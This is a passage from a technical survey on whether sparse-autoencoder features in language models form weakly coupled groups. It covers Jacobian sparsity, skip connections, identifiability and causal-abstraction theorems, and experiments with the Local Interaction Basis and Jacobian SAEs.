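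Statistics from Farnik and colleagues suggest that the set of all connections is much larger than the set for any one token. In 10,000 web documents, they counted how often each pair of features had a nonzero derivative, leaving out pairs that never did. In Pythia-410m, an open language model with 410 million parameters, the median pair appeared 6 times and the average pair 119 times, so most pairs are rare and a few are very common. A token has up to 1,024 nonzero entries, and 1,024 divided by 119 is about 8.6, so the sample contains nearly nine different pairs per token. At that rate, a million tokens would give almost nine million pairs. These counts include connections of any strength, so the number of strong ones is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

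Methods that analyze a whole model on a task also measure only part of it at a time. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies sparse feature circuits, a method that scores how much each feature contributes to a task, to Gemma-2-2B, with 425,984 features across its 26 layers. A feature can get a nonzero score only if its activation differs between an original input and an altered one. On any one example, about 10,700 to 31,100 features (2.5% to 7.3%) meet that condition.

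The number of connections also depends on how accurate a description has to be. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates which part of a given size best reproduces a model's full output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, is enough to recover the most likely next tokens, but recovering the rest of the distribution takes a larger part. A claim that a model has few connections therefore needs a stated tolerance, as does a claim of weak coupling.

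One could instead look for connections that are the same on every input. Ameisen and colleagues compute such fixed weights by multiplying the direction one feature writes into the residual stream with the direction a later feature reads from it. The resulting connections are dense because millions of features share the stream, so all of them have some connection. Even two features that are never active together can have a large weight, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. To suppress interference, they scale each weight by how often and how strongly its two features are active together. Many more of the top connections then make sense, but some extremely small weights also become strong, so the ranking depends heavily on the co-activation statistics.

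Weighting by co-activation also hides inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so their connection gets almost no weight. A Jacobian restricted to active features misses inhibition too. For example, if a downstream feature is *b* = ReLU(1 − *a*) and *a* = 2, then *b* is off and its derivative is 0, but removing *a* raises *b* to 1. Ameisen and colleagues found an example of such inhibition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people and things suppress features for being unable to answer. If the suppressing features belong to one group and the suppressed features to another, the two groups interact strongly on exactly the inputs where the Jacobian has no entry for that interaction.

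### Many different steps

Hartfiel's proof, like the original, works with the powers of one matrix. A network, however, applies each layer once, and each layer has its own weights. We can put the features of all the layers into one large matrix, with a nonzero entry wherever one feature directly affects another. If we list the features in order of depth, features affect only later ones, so every nonzero entry lies on one side of the diagonal. The matrix is therefore strictly triangular, and all its eigenvalues are zero.

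The eigenvalues are zero whether the network splits perfectly into groups or not at all, and they stay zero if every connection becomes a thousand times stronger. So there are none near 1 to count and no gap between slow and fast ones. Fisher and Ando's extension to triangular systems does not help either, because it relies on the eigenvalues of each group's block, which are also zero here, since each block is strictly triangular.

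A model does apply the same layers repeatedly when it generates text, once for each new token. But each run influences the next through attention and through the token it produced, and the Jacobian of a single MLP includes neither path.

Something like the first theorem survives without eigenvalues. Suppose the same groups run through all *L* layers, so that the features of a group after one layer are its inputs to the next. Write the Jacobian of layer *l* as

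Jₗ = Bₗ + εCₗ,

where Bₗ holds the entries within groups and εCₗ those between them. As the norm of a matrix, take its largest absolute row sum: add up the absolute values in each row and keep the largest total. Let every Bₗ have a norm of at most *b* and every Cₗ a norm of at most 1. The combined effect of all the layers on a small change is the product of their Jacobians. Multiplying it out gives 2ᴸ terms, each with either B or εC from every layer. The term made only of Bs stays within groups. A term with *j* factors of εC has a norm of at most *b*ᴸ⁻ʲεʲ. Adding up all the terms with at least one such factor gives, by the binomial theorem,

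norm of the off-block part after *L* layers ≤ (*b* + ε)ᴸ − *b*ᴸ.

For *b* = 1, ε = 0.01 and 24 layers, the bound is about 0.27, so coupling of 1% per layer can grow to 27% by the last layer. For the four-state Markov chain of the previous section, with 99% within groups and 1% between them, the bound after 24 steps is 0.21 and the true value is 0.19. The bound is exact if influence that leaves a group always moves on to new groups and never returns or cancels.

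| Coupling per layer (ε), with *b* = 1 | 6 layers | 24 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 8.8 | about 9,400 |

Dayar and Stewart say the degree of coupling in nearly decomposable Markov chains is generally below 0.1. In a 24-layer network, coupling near that limit in each layer could add up to a large off-block part. To keep the off-block part below 0.05, ε has to be about 0.002 or less per layer.

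The number of layers thus corresponds to time in the theorems, and a network of moderate depth can stay in the short run throughout. The second theorem has no similar counterpart in a network. It lets one variable stand for a whole group because repeatedly applying the same matrix gradually reduces the differences within it. Different layers have no common equilibrium to approach, and a network that computes something useful from a group of features presumably depends on the differences between them.

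Limiting the number of connections gives no comparable guarantee. If every feature has *m* incoming connections per layer, up to *m*ᴸ paths lead to each final feature across *L* layers. With 24 layers, that is almost 17 million paths for two connections per feature and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for five. Most of these paths may carry very little influence, but only a limit on the strength of the connections ensures this. If each connection has a strength of at most *w*, the total influence along all the paths is at most (*mw*)ᴸ, so a low *m* keeps the total small only if *w* is limited too.

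### The skip connection

The calculation above needs the Jacobian of a whole transformer layer, but Farnik and colleagues compute the Jacobian of the MLP alone. Their downstream SAE describes the MLP's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. That output is only a small part of the next MLP's input, so one cannot multiply the MLP Jacobians of successive layers together.

Leaving out attention, and using one dictionary for the stream before and after the layer, the Jacobian of the whole layer is approximately

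I + M,

where M is the effect of the MLP and the identity matrix I stands for the skip connection. The difference is large. Let the part of M within groups have norm 0.1 and the part between groups norm 0.01. Multiplying 24 matrices like M would leave an off-block part of at most 10⁻²³, as if the groups were completely isolated. With the identity included, *b* is 1.1 and the bound is 2.4, compared with at most 9.8 within groups.

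The skip connection also prevents us from renumbering features separately on each side of the layer. It carries every direction through unchanged, so a feature is the same variable before and after the layer. Suppose the MLP Jacobian M is the cyclic permutation, with one entry per row. As a map between two separate dictionaries, M splits into isolated pairs. But in I + M, every feature depends equally on itself and its neighbour, as in the ring in the earlier table of three Jacobians. The layer therefore has no weakly coupled groups, even though M is as sparse as it can be without leaving features unconnected.

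If the dictionaries before and after the layer differ, the skip connection is not sparse, because its entries are dot products between the decoder directions of the first dictionary and the encoder directions of the second. For random directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, such a product has an average absolute value of about 0.025. With 32 active features, the absolute values of the 31 products with unrelated features add up to almost 0.8. This is only a rough guide, since trained directions are not random and positive and negative products partly cancel, but it is too large to assume that the skip connection keeps groups of features separate.

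Attention adds further paths. Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed how much each token attends to the others, and replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse substitute whose features can write to all later layers. The Jacobian between two points of the stream is then a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either follows the skip connection or passes through one attention head, which can move it to another token. Each edge sums all these paths, so it includes the skip connection that an MLP Jacobian omits. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features to test the graph's predictions, the predictions were reasonably good a few layers downstream but much worse many layers downstream.

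### Interactions without a first derivative

In a linear system, the coefficients fully describe how one variable influences another. In a nonlinear system, two features can interact in their effect on a downstream feature even when its first derivatives with respect to both are zero. For example, if the downstream feature is the product *s*₁*s*₂, its derivative with respect to *s*₁ is *s*₂. When *s*₂ is zero, so is this derivative, although *s*₁ matters as soon as *s*₂ becomes active. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are both zero, both Jacobian entries are zero, and only the mixed second derivative shows the interaction.

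Larger changes to one feature at a time do not reveal the interaction either. With *s*₂ fixed, the product is linear in *s*₁, so the derivative predicts the effect of any change in *s*₁ exactly. Farnik and colleagues report that derivatives predicted the effect of a sizeable change in a single upstream feature for 97.7% of the pairs they tested, but features that interact only by multiplication would pass the same test. Ordinary ReLU neurons can also behave like this. For example, ReLU(*s*₁ + *s*₂ − 1) stays at 0 if either feature alone rises from 0 to 1, but reaches 1 if both do.

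Language models multiply features in at least two places. Most recent models use gated MLPs, which multiply the outputs of two sets of neurons, but Farnik and colleagues' method so far handles only the older, ungated kind. In attention, how strongly one token attends to another depends on products of one token's features with the other's. Ameisen and colleagues point out that one could attribute attention to pairs of features, though this would increase complexity quadratically. With about a hundred active features per token, each pair of tokens would have some 10,000 feature pairs.

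Because they hold attention fixed, their graphs leave out such effects, and the omission is sometimes serious. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows a direct connection from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. But the model attends to that word because "Aunt" came before it, and the graph has no edge for this. A grouping based on the graph could therefore put "Aunt" and "Sally" in separate groups with no connection between them.

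If features have few dependencies between them, their Jacobian is sparse, but a Jacobian that is sparse at one input does not show that the dependencies are few, because others may appear at different inputs. For a smooth function, a derivative that is zero throughout a connected range of inputs does rule out dependence within that range.

Bousquet and Slotine's theorem for nonlinear systems deals with this by bounding the coupling terms themselves at every state the system can reach, rather than relying on a derivative at one point. The terms may grow at most in proportion to the system's distance from equilibrium. A product of two unbounded variables would break this bound because it grows faster than either variable.

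### A criterion for weak coupling in a network

Neither property implies the other. The ring is sparse but has no weakly coupled groups, and Courtois's matrix has such groups even though most of its entries are nonzero. A criterion that matches weak coupling must specify the groups, the units and the range of inputs, and must cover the whole layer.

Let the same groups run through all *L* layers, and let σᵢ be the typical size of feature *i*. Let F be the complete map of one layer, with its attention part, MLP part and skip connections, acting on the features at all tokens. Finally, choose a range R of states for which the claim should hold. R has to include mixtures, in which one group has the values from one input and the other groups have the values from another. The features are then weakly coupled, with strength ε, if three conditions hold for every group *g* at every layer:

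1. **Little influence from outside.** If two states in R agree on all the features in *g*, then the values that F gives for any downstream feature *i* in *g* differ by at most εσᵢ.
2. **Limited amplification inside.** If two states in R agree on everything outside *g*, and differ by at most δσⱼ on each feature *j* in *g*, then the values that F gives for any downstream feature *i* in *g* differ by at most *b*δσᵢ.
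3. **Weak enough for the depth.** The sum ε(1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᴸ⁻¹) is no larger than the error one is willing to accept.

The third condition follows from the other two. If two runs of the network start with the same values in group *g* and different values everywhere else, then after one layer they differ within *g* by at most ε, in units of typical size. Each later layer multiplies that difference by at most *b* and adds at most another ε. For *b* = 1, the difference after 24 layers is at most 24ε, or 0.24 if ε is 0.01. Someone who explained group *g* and ignored the rest of the network would then be wrong about each feature in *g* by at most a quarter of that feature's typical size, for any input in the range.

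If *b* is below 1, the total never exceeds ε/(1 − *b*), however deep the network. The condition *b* < 1 corresponds to the contraction that Bousquet and Slotine require. But a skip connection alone gives *b* = 1, so *b* falls below 1 only if the layer's other parts reduce differences within the group.

For a linear layer, the first condition comes close to a statement about a Jacobian. If each outside feature changes by no more than its typical size, the condition becomes

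Σⱼ |Jᵢⱼ| σⱼ / σᵢ ≤ ε,

with *j* running over the features outside the group. This is an off-block row total in units that one can compare across features. It is easy to compute, and it can reject a bad grouping quickly. It cannot confirm a good one, because the condition has to hold across the whole range and for changes to many features at once.

Some groupings meet the criterion trivially. A single group containing every feature passes with ε = 0, as does a separate group for each feature if the layers only carry the stream forward. A claim of weak coupling should therefore give the number and sizes of the groups, and compare ε with its value for random groups of the same sizes. It should also account for the reconstruction error, which belongs to no group but still affects later features. TopK makes features enter and leave the active set abruptly, which violates the second condition whenever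 two features are nearly tied for the last place in the set. The criterion can then hold at best for a stated share of inputs.

Penalizing only the connections between groups of features would target weak coupling directly, unlike penalizing the whole Jacobian. But the groups would have to be known before training or learned along with the features.

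## Theorems that connect derivatives to the choice of variables

Ando and Simon's theorems take the groups as given. Several newer theorems instead start from a system whose true variables are hidden and give conditions, mostly on derivatives, under which a learning method must recover those variables or groups. Their main applications are images, biological measurements and small networks. SAE features in language models violate several of these theorems' assumptions, though which ones differs by theorem.

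### Complex interactions inside a group, simple ones between groups

In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) propose that how parts interact determines whether they belong to a single concept. Parts of the same concept, on their proposal, interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, a car's front half cannot move without its back half, but the car can move without changing the buildings around it. Separate concepts can still affect each other, as when a shiny cube in a picture reflects a nearby cylinder.

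The formal definition assumes that a smooth function *f*, the generator, produces the data (such as the pixels of an image) from hidden variables *z*. The variables fall into groups, one per concept. The order *n* of the interaction between two variables *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ from different groups depends on which derivatives of the outputs *f*ₗ are zero everywhere.

| Order *n* | What must be zero for every output | What the two groups can still do |
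|---|---|---|
| 0 | (∂*f*ₗ/∂*z*ᵢ) · (∂*f*ₗ/∂*z*ⱼ) | Affect different outputs only |
| 1 | ∂²*f*ₗ/∂*z*ᵢ∂*z*ⱼ | Add their effects in the same output |
| 2 | Every third derivative that involves both *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ | Also multiply, with a constant coefficient |

For any integer *n* ≥ 1, two groups interact at most at order *n* if every derivative of order *n* + 1 that involves both groups is zero. Interaction asymmetry requires that different groups interact at most at order *n* and that, at every value of *z*, any split of a group into two parts leaves at least one nonzero derivative of order *n* + 1 involving both parts.

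The output *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₃*z*₄ has first derivatives *z*₂, *z*₁, *z*₄ and *z*₃, which are usually all nonzero, so counting the nonzero entries of the Jacobian does not show how the variables are grouped. The mixed second derivatives do show this, because they are nonzero only for the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4).

In this example, the mixed derivative depends on the choice of coordinates. If we describe the first group by *u* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *v* = *z*₁ − *z*₂, the product *z*₁*z*₂ becomes (*u*² − *v*²)/4, whose mixed derivative is zero. The group then splits into two, although *u* and *v* carry the same information as *z*₁ and *z*₂. Brady and colleagues therefore require the asymmetry to hold under every invertible linear change of coordinates inside a group. A second output containing *z*₁² − *z*₂² would meet this requirement for the first group, because that expression equals *uv*, and no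 single linear change of coordinates removes the mixed derivative from both outputs.

Their disentanglement theorem covers *n* = 0, 1 and 2. It assumes that:

- *f* is smooth and has a smooth inverse;
- the asymmetry holds in all such coordinates;
- the derivatives belonging to different groups meet a linear independence condition, called sufficient independence;
- the hidden values behind the data fill a connected region of full dimension (with a further technical condition on its shape).

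If a trained model also maps its own variables smoothly and invertibly to the data, and its groups of variables interact at most at order *n*, then each of the model's groups is an invertible function of exactly one true group.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model splits one true group across two of its own. Because both maps are invertible, the model still has to encode the whole group, so two parts with an interaction of order *n* + 1 end up in different model groups. The model allows interactions only up to order *n* between groups, so it could reproduce the data only if the change of variables removed the higher-order interaction. The second and third assumptions rule that out.

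This condition is closer to Simon's "strong inside, weak between" than a count of nonzero entries is, because it specifies a grouping and compares interactions within groups to those between them. It also detects products of features, which first derivatives can miss. But it measures the complexity of interactions, not their strength. For example, at order 1, a strongly coupled system can pass because two groups can each add a contribution of any size to the same output, while a weakly coupled system can fail because of a term between groups as small as 0.001*z₁*z₃.

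A second theorem addresses whether ignored features might behave differently at another input. If interactions are limited to order *n*, the generator must be a sum of separate functions, one per group, plus a polynomial of degree at most *n* that links them. The values of a polynomial of known degree in a small region determine it everywhere. Brady and colleagues use this to prove that a model which recovers the groups on the combinations in its training data also recovers them on new combinations of the same group values. The proof requires the limit on interactions to hold for all values, including those never seen in training, which their training method does not enforce.

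Their experiments suggest that limiting the number of variables matters at least as much as limiting interactions. They trained an autoencoder on pictures of objects that cast shadows and reflections, and scored how far each pixel depended on a single group of variables. The score was 54.8% without penalties, 51.6% with a penalty on interactions alone, 80.3% with a penalty on the information the variables carry, and 83.8% with both. A decoder that processes objects almost separately scored 95.3% but failed to reproduce the reflections, so a high score can mean that a model has left out real interactions.

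SAEs violate the invertibility assumption because, with 32,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, many combinations of activations decode to the same vector. Allowing only 32 active features can restore a unique answer, but the activations then lie on 32-dimensional slices of the 32,000-dimensional space, and the theorem needs a region of full dimension. The decoder is also linear, so all its second derivatives are zero, both within and between groups, and there is no asymmetry at orders 1 and 2.

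A better candidate for *f* is the nonlinear map from upstream features through the MLP. If its activation function is smooth, the theorem might apply separately to each set of active features. The groups could still change from one set to the next, because the theorem keeps them fixed only within a connected region. Measurement is needed to determine whether features in a real model interact more within groups than between them.

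### Recovering variables from the zeros of a Jacobian

Nonlinear independent component analysis tries to recover individual hidden variables *x* from observations *y* = *g*\*(*x*) when the mixing function *g*\* is unknown. Without further assumptions this is impossible, since many sets of variables explain the same data. One way to narrow them down is to prefer a sparse Jacobian. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, build on a theorem of this kind by Zheng, Ng and Zhang from 2022. In the form they use, *g*\* is a smooth, invertible map from *D* variables to *D* outputs, and variable *k* "influences" output *i* if the derivative is nonzero at one or more points. The theorem has two main assumptions:

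1. **Structural sparsity.** For every variable *k*, there is a set of outputs such that *k* is the only variable influencing all of them.
2. **Varied derivatives.** For every output, the gradients at different points span all the directions open to it, given which variables influence it. A technical condition on the learned map excludes special cancellations.

Let *ĝ* be an invertible map that reproduces the distribution of the observations with as few nonzero Jacobian entries as possible, on average. Then

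*ĝ*⁻¹(*y*) = *h*(Π*x*),

where Π reorders the variables and *h* applies a separate invertible function to each. The learner recovers every variable, except for its position in the list and its scale.

Structural sparsity means that, of any two variables, each affects at least one output that the other does not. Any rival solution is *g*\* preceded by some mixing of the variables, so its Jacobian is the Jacobian of *g*\* times that of the mixing. If the mixing adds variable 1's column to variable 2's, the new column is nonzero wherever either old column was, unless entries cancel. Variable 1 affects at least one output that variable 2 does not, so the new column has more nonzero entries than variable 2's old one. The second assumption rules out cancellations that would offset this increase at every point.

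The earlier matrices show that this has little to do with weak coupling. In the ring, only upstream feature 2 influences both downstream 1 and downstream 2, and the same pattern holds all the way round, so the ring meets the first assumption. Slightly unequal strengths also make its matrix invertible. The two-room matrix fails because every feature influences every output. It would fail even with exact zeros between the rooms, since features 1 and 2 would still influence exactly the same outputs. The theorem identifies variables by their different connections, so it cannot handle tightly bound groups in which everything influences everything. It can justify a choice of features, but it does not justify studying some of them without the rest.

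Shrestha and colleagues apply the theorem to domain transfer, which means learning a map between two kinds of data, such as upright and rotated digits, from unpaired examples of each. Matching the distributions doesn't determine the map. For example, if *x* follows a bell curve with mean μ, then 2μ − *x* has the same distribution, so a map that flips *x* first matches equally well but pairs the wrong items. They look for the invertible map with the fewest nonzero Jacobian entries among those that match the distributions and get one known pair right. Under the assumptions above, this map equals the true one almost everywhere, with probability one.

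The proof first uses sparsity to show that the recovered variables can differ from the true ones only by a reordering and a separate function of each variable. Matching the distributions then leaves at most two smooth functions per variable, so at most 2ᴰ · *D*! candidates remain, or 48 for three variables. Each wrong candidate agrees with the true map only on a set of probability zero, so a randomly drawn pair rules out all of them.

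Computing a full Jacobian takes about *D* backward passes, which is too slow for images. Their substitute nudges a few inputs at once and measures how much the output changes:

penalty = average of ‖(*g*(*x* + δ*z*) − *g*(*x*)) / δ‖₁.

Here δ is a small step, and *z* is a random vector with *S* nonzero entries, drawn from a bell curve. Each probe needs only two forward passes. They prove that the number of nonzero entries in J*z*, averaged over probes and multiplied by *D*/*S*, is at most the true count for J and at least

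1 − (*S* − 1)(*T* − 1) / (2(*D* − 1))

times that count, where *T* is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row. For *D* = 1,024 and rows of up to 10 entries, the estimate is at least 92% of the true count with *S* = 20, but the guarantee falls to 56% with *S* = 102. Both values of *S* come from their experiments.

The guarantee concerns a count, but the training penalty is a sum of absolute values. If each probe *z* has one nonzero entry, that sum is proportional to the L1 norm of the Jacobian. If *z* had no zeros, it would be proportional to the sum of the rows' Euclidean lengths. Rotating the inputs does not change those lengths, so the penalty would not favour any particular set of variables. *S* therefore has to stay small for the penalty to favour one set of variables over another.

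On the digits, the full method reached an error of 0.20. Matching distributions alone gave 0.50, adding only the sparsity penalty gave 0.63, and adding only the known pair gave 0.65, so sparsity did not find the right map without the known pair. The harder task of turning outlines of shoes into rotated photographs used ten pairs. The paper attributes the need for more than one pair partly to the Jacobians being only approximately sparse.

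Language models also fail to meet the assumptions in other ways. A map between two dictionaries of 32,000 features that passes through 1,000 dimensions has a Jacobian of rank at most 1,000, so it cannot be invertible. Farnik and colleagues note that exact zeros between active features are rare. The first assumption also concerns every connection that appears at any input, a far larger set than the connections on one token. Shrestha and colleagues had to replace a normalization step in their image network because it made each output depend on all positions. Transformers normalize the whole stream vector before each MLP, which has a similar effect on any Jacobian that includes this step.

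Jacobian SAEs have a further problem because they learn the variables on both sides, whereas in the theorem the outputs are fixed and only the inputs are unknown. If both are free, a sparse Jacobian alone cannot identify the features. For an invertible linear layer *y* = A*x*, one can choose any basis for *x* and use A times that basis for *y*, and the Jacobian becomes the identity. If a Jacobian SAE finds the right features, it must therefore be because a few active features have to reconstruct each side accurately, perhaps in combination with the Jacobian penalty.

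### Coarse models that agree with fine ones under interventions

Even correctly identified variables may not form a usable model of the system. Causal abstraction tests whether they do by comparing a fine causal model, such as a network's neurons, with a coarse one that has fewer variables. A state map τ translates fine values into coarse ones, and an intervention map ω translates interventions on the fine model into interventions on the coarse one. The abstraction is exact if intervening on the fine model and translating the result with τ always gives the same coarse values as translating the intervention with ω and running the coarse model.

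Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, measure how far a coarse model falls short of this by the abstraction error

Δ = average of *d*(τ(L(*i*, *u*)), H(ω(*i*), *u*)).

L(*i*, *u*) is the outcome of the fine model under intervention *i* and background conditions *u*, H is the corresponding outcome of the coarse model, and *d* is a distance. The average runs over a chosen distribution of interventions and conditions.

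Replacing each of Simon's rooms with one temperature is an abstraction of this kind, and so is replacing each group of a Markov chain with its total probability. In the earlier variant, state 1 sends 2% of its probability to the other group and state 2 sends nothing. The group therefore keeps 98% after one step if all the probability starts in state 1, and 100% if it all starts in state 2. The coarse model, built from the settled proportions, predicts 99.1% in both cases. Its error is about one percentage point on average, and almost zero if we let the group settle first.

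Saulus and colleagues learn the coarse model from data. They assume that the fine variables influence each other only through a smaller number of hidden factors, and prove that these factors then form an exact abstraction. For the pattern of connections to be unique, every factor also needs two "anchors", one variable that feeds no other factor and one that no other factor feeds. The hidden-factor assumption resembles low-rank coupling, which Bousquet and Slotine distinguish from weak coupling, since the influences can be strong as long as they pass through few channels.

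Their bound ties the abstraction error to training. Let *R* be the model's total squared error in predicting the fine variables from the factors. If all the learned functions are Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit on how much each output changes per unit of input, then

Δ ≤ ‖M‖ · (1 + ‖MN‖ + … + ‖MN‖ᵞ⁻¹) · *R*.

M has an entry 2*L*² wherever a variable feeds a factor with Lipschitz constant *L*, and N has an entry ℓ² wherever a factor feeds a variable with constant ℓ. The norm is the largest column sum, and γ is at most the number of factors. The proof also assumes that the connections have no loops, that distances are squared and that the noise is Gaussian. Under the Gaussian model, *R* is at most 2σ²(−*S* − *C*), where *S* is the log-likelihood that training maximizes, σ² is the largest noise variance and *C* does not depend on the prediction errors. With the constants held fixed,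 the bound falls in proportion to the increase in *S*.

Like the last condition of the criterion for weak coupling proposed above, the bound multiplies an error per step by a series that grows with amplification and depth. Sparsity lowers the bound only through the column sums, so a few strong connections can raise it as much as many weak ones. The constant can also be very large. It is about 34 million for a chain of 24 factors in which each depends on the previous one through a single variable and all Lipschitz constants equal 1. Adding the errors before squaring gives a constant of at most about 243, so most of the excess comes from a factor of two that the proof introduces at every step.

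In a small test, Saulus and colleagues trained five networks to recognize multiples of 6 and fitted three factors to their 96 neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. Divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32 on a measure that also detects nonlinear relations, though unrelated primes scored 0.14 or less. They have not yet tested whether changing a factor affects a network as the coarse model predicts.

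An SAE does not fit this scheme well either. Its dictionary has more variables than the vector it describes, so it is not coarse until someone groups the features. Most combinations of feature values also correspond to no vector, so the coarse model would contain states that the network can never produce. The bound requires a Lipschitz constant, which a TopK encoder lacks because it switches features on and off abruptly, but a ReLU encoder avoids this problem. It is harder to judge whether the features have anchors. If most neurons have one main function, as Cammarata estimates, many features may have a neuron nearly to themselves, but the theorem requires this of every factor.

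Leaving variables out of the coarse model is a separate risk, and the main one when an explanation covers only a few features. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) test for this by also perturbing the omitted variables when they compute the abstraction error, and counting any effect on the coarse outcome as an error. They compared more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations, from gases to a simulated processor. In six experiments with deliberately broken explanations, only measures that included this test detected every fault, and the same measures missed two of the six without it.

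About 30 random interventions were enough for most of the systems, but exposing an explanation that is wrong on a fraction *p* of inputs takes on the order of 1/*p* interventions. Most connections between features are rare, so testing them can take many more. Méloux and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently contrived state map can make a bad explanation pass. An SAE's encoder is too simple to allow much of this, but the risk is greater when a researcher groups features by hand after seeing the results.

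## Experiments that train features to have a sparse Jacobian

SAE features violate these theorems' assumptions, so only experiments can show whether a search for sparse connections finds useful features in a language model. The first attempt covered here limited the number of features to the number of dimensions. Jacobian SAEs use much larger dictionaries and penalize the derivatives directly.

### The Local Interaction Basis

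*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a network has no more features than dimensions. If so, the right change of coordinates would be enough to reveal the features.

They choose the coordinates of each layer in two steps. Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They drop directions with almost no variance and rescale the others to a variance of 1. Any rotation now preserves these equal variances, and the second step uses that freedom. Working backwards from the last layer, they compute the Jacobian J of the next layer's features at every input and rotate the coordinates to the eigenvectors of

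M = average over inputs of JᵀJ.

These are the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked on top of each other. A direction with an eigenvalue near zero varies but has almost no effect on the next layer, so they drop it too.

This rotation makes the columns of the stacked Jacobian perpendicular, but not necessarily sparse. Suppose the Jacobian at a single input is [[2, 1], [2, −1]]. Its columns are already perpendicular, so the method leaves all four entries nonzero. Rotating the upstream coordinates by about 27 degrees would give roughly [[2.24, 0], [1.34, −1.79]], which has only three nonzero entries. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their rotation as a guess at the best basis and have not proved that it always gives the sparsest interactions.

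They compared bases by estimating the size of every edge, removing edges from smallest to largest, and counting how many the network needed to keep its performance. The baseline was PCA alone.

The first test case was five small transformers that add numbers modulo 113. The new basis needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention part in all five models, but across the MLP part in only three. In the middle of the network, the new basis included 3 features that later layers ignore, totaled across the five models, compared with 14 for PCA. Such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, but the new features were no more likely than PCA's to match a single frequency.

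They also ran a clustering algorithm on the edges. After adjusting one setting, they found that the clusters mostly separated the network's main frequencies in the model they had picked as the clearest example. The clusters were less clear in the other models.

The method did better on small networks that classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories. It needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer of all five networks. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough, compared with 3,600 possible connections between two hidden layers of 60 neurons. In each layer, a single direction carried most of the distinction between animals and vehicles. When Bushnaq and colleagues set one of these directions to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

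The results on language models were poor. In GPT-2 small, removing 80% to 95% of the edges in either basis increased the loss by 0.1, which the researchers considered relatively large. The new basis did slightly better, but the results were noisy. Its advantage was consistent in the attention and MLP layers of the much smaller Tinystories-1M. The researchers judged that raising the removable share in GPT-2 small from about 80% to 90% would not make a different kind of analysis possible. Removing 90% of the edges between two sets of 768 directions would still leave about 59,000.

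The features were no easier to interpret either. The first four directions in GPT-2 small tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others examined had no clear meaning, and PCA's directions were similar. The experiments gave no evidence of modules in the language models.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the assumption about the number of features was wrong for language models. The example above suggests another possible cause, that perpendicular columns are a weak substitute for sparse ones. The team's experiments cannot distinguish between these two causes.

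### The objective of a Jacobian SAE

Farnik and colleagues train one SAE on an MLP's input *x* and another on its output *y*. The function that connects their features is

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k,

read from right to left: TopK (τ_k), the upstream decoder (d_x), the MLP (f) and the downstream encoder (e_y).

The TopK step sets the derivatives with respect to inactive features to zero. It leaves the activations unchanged, because the upstream SAE has already set all but *k* of them to zero. Without this step, the Jacobian would include the effect of switching on one more feature, even though this SAE can never have *k* + 1 active features.

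The training loss is

L = MSE(*x*, *x̂*) + MSE(*y*, *ŷ*) + (λ/*k*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|.

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors of the two SAEs. The third is a coefficient λ times the average absolute value of the *k*² Jacobian entries that can be nonzero. With λ = 0, the loss trains two ordinary SAEs independently.

The closed form of the Jacobian given earlier comes from following one small change through the function:

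1. A small increase in an active upstream feature *j* moves the reconstructed input along *d*ⱼ, the feature's column in the decoder.
2. The MLP's first matrix turns this movement into a change of W₁*d*ⱼ in the neurons' inputs.
3. Each neuron ℓ multiplies its share of the change by its slope φ′(*z*ℓ).
4. The second matrix W₂ carries the result to the output, where an active downstream feature *i* reads it with its encoder row *w*ᵢ.

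Adding up the contributions of all neurons gives

Jᵢⱼ = Σℓ (*w*ᵢW₂)ℓ · φ′(*z*ℓ) · (W₁*d*ⱼ)ℓ.

Each term is the product of how strongly the neuron affects feature *i*, how responsive the neuron is at this input, and how strongly feature *j* affects the neuron. An entry can therefore be small because few neurons connect the two features or because the contributions of many neurons cancel, and the penalty is equally low in either case.

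If the stream has *m* dimensions and there are *h* neurons, the selected encoder rows form a *k*-by-*m* matrix, W₂ is *m*-by-*h*, the diagonal matrix of slopes is *h*-by-*h*, W₁ is *h*-by-*m*, and the selected decoder columns form an *m*-by-*k* matrix. Their product, in this order, is *k*-by-*k*.

For a batch of 1,000 tokens, keeping only the active features cuts the number of derivatives from about a trillion to about a million. Automatic differentiation would need 32 backward passes per token, which the formula replaces with three matrix multiplications and some operations on single neurons.

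To keep training stable, Farnik and colleagues run the MLP on the true input *x*, so both SAEs learn from activations that occur in the model. They originally ran it on the reconstruction *x̂*, as the definition of f_s implies, but then every change in the upstream SAE altered the downstream SAE's training data, which were meaningless early in training.

On Pythia-70m, training a Jacobian SAE pair on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. Training two ordinary SAEs one after the other would take 66 minutes, so the penalty adds little training time.

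### How sparse the Jacobian becomes, and at what cost

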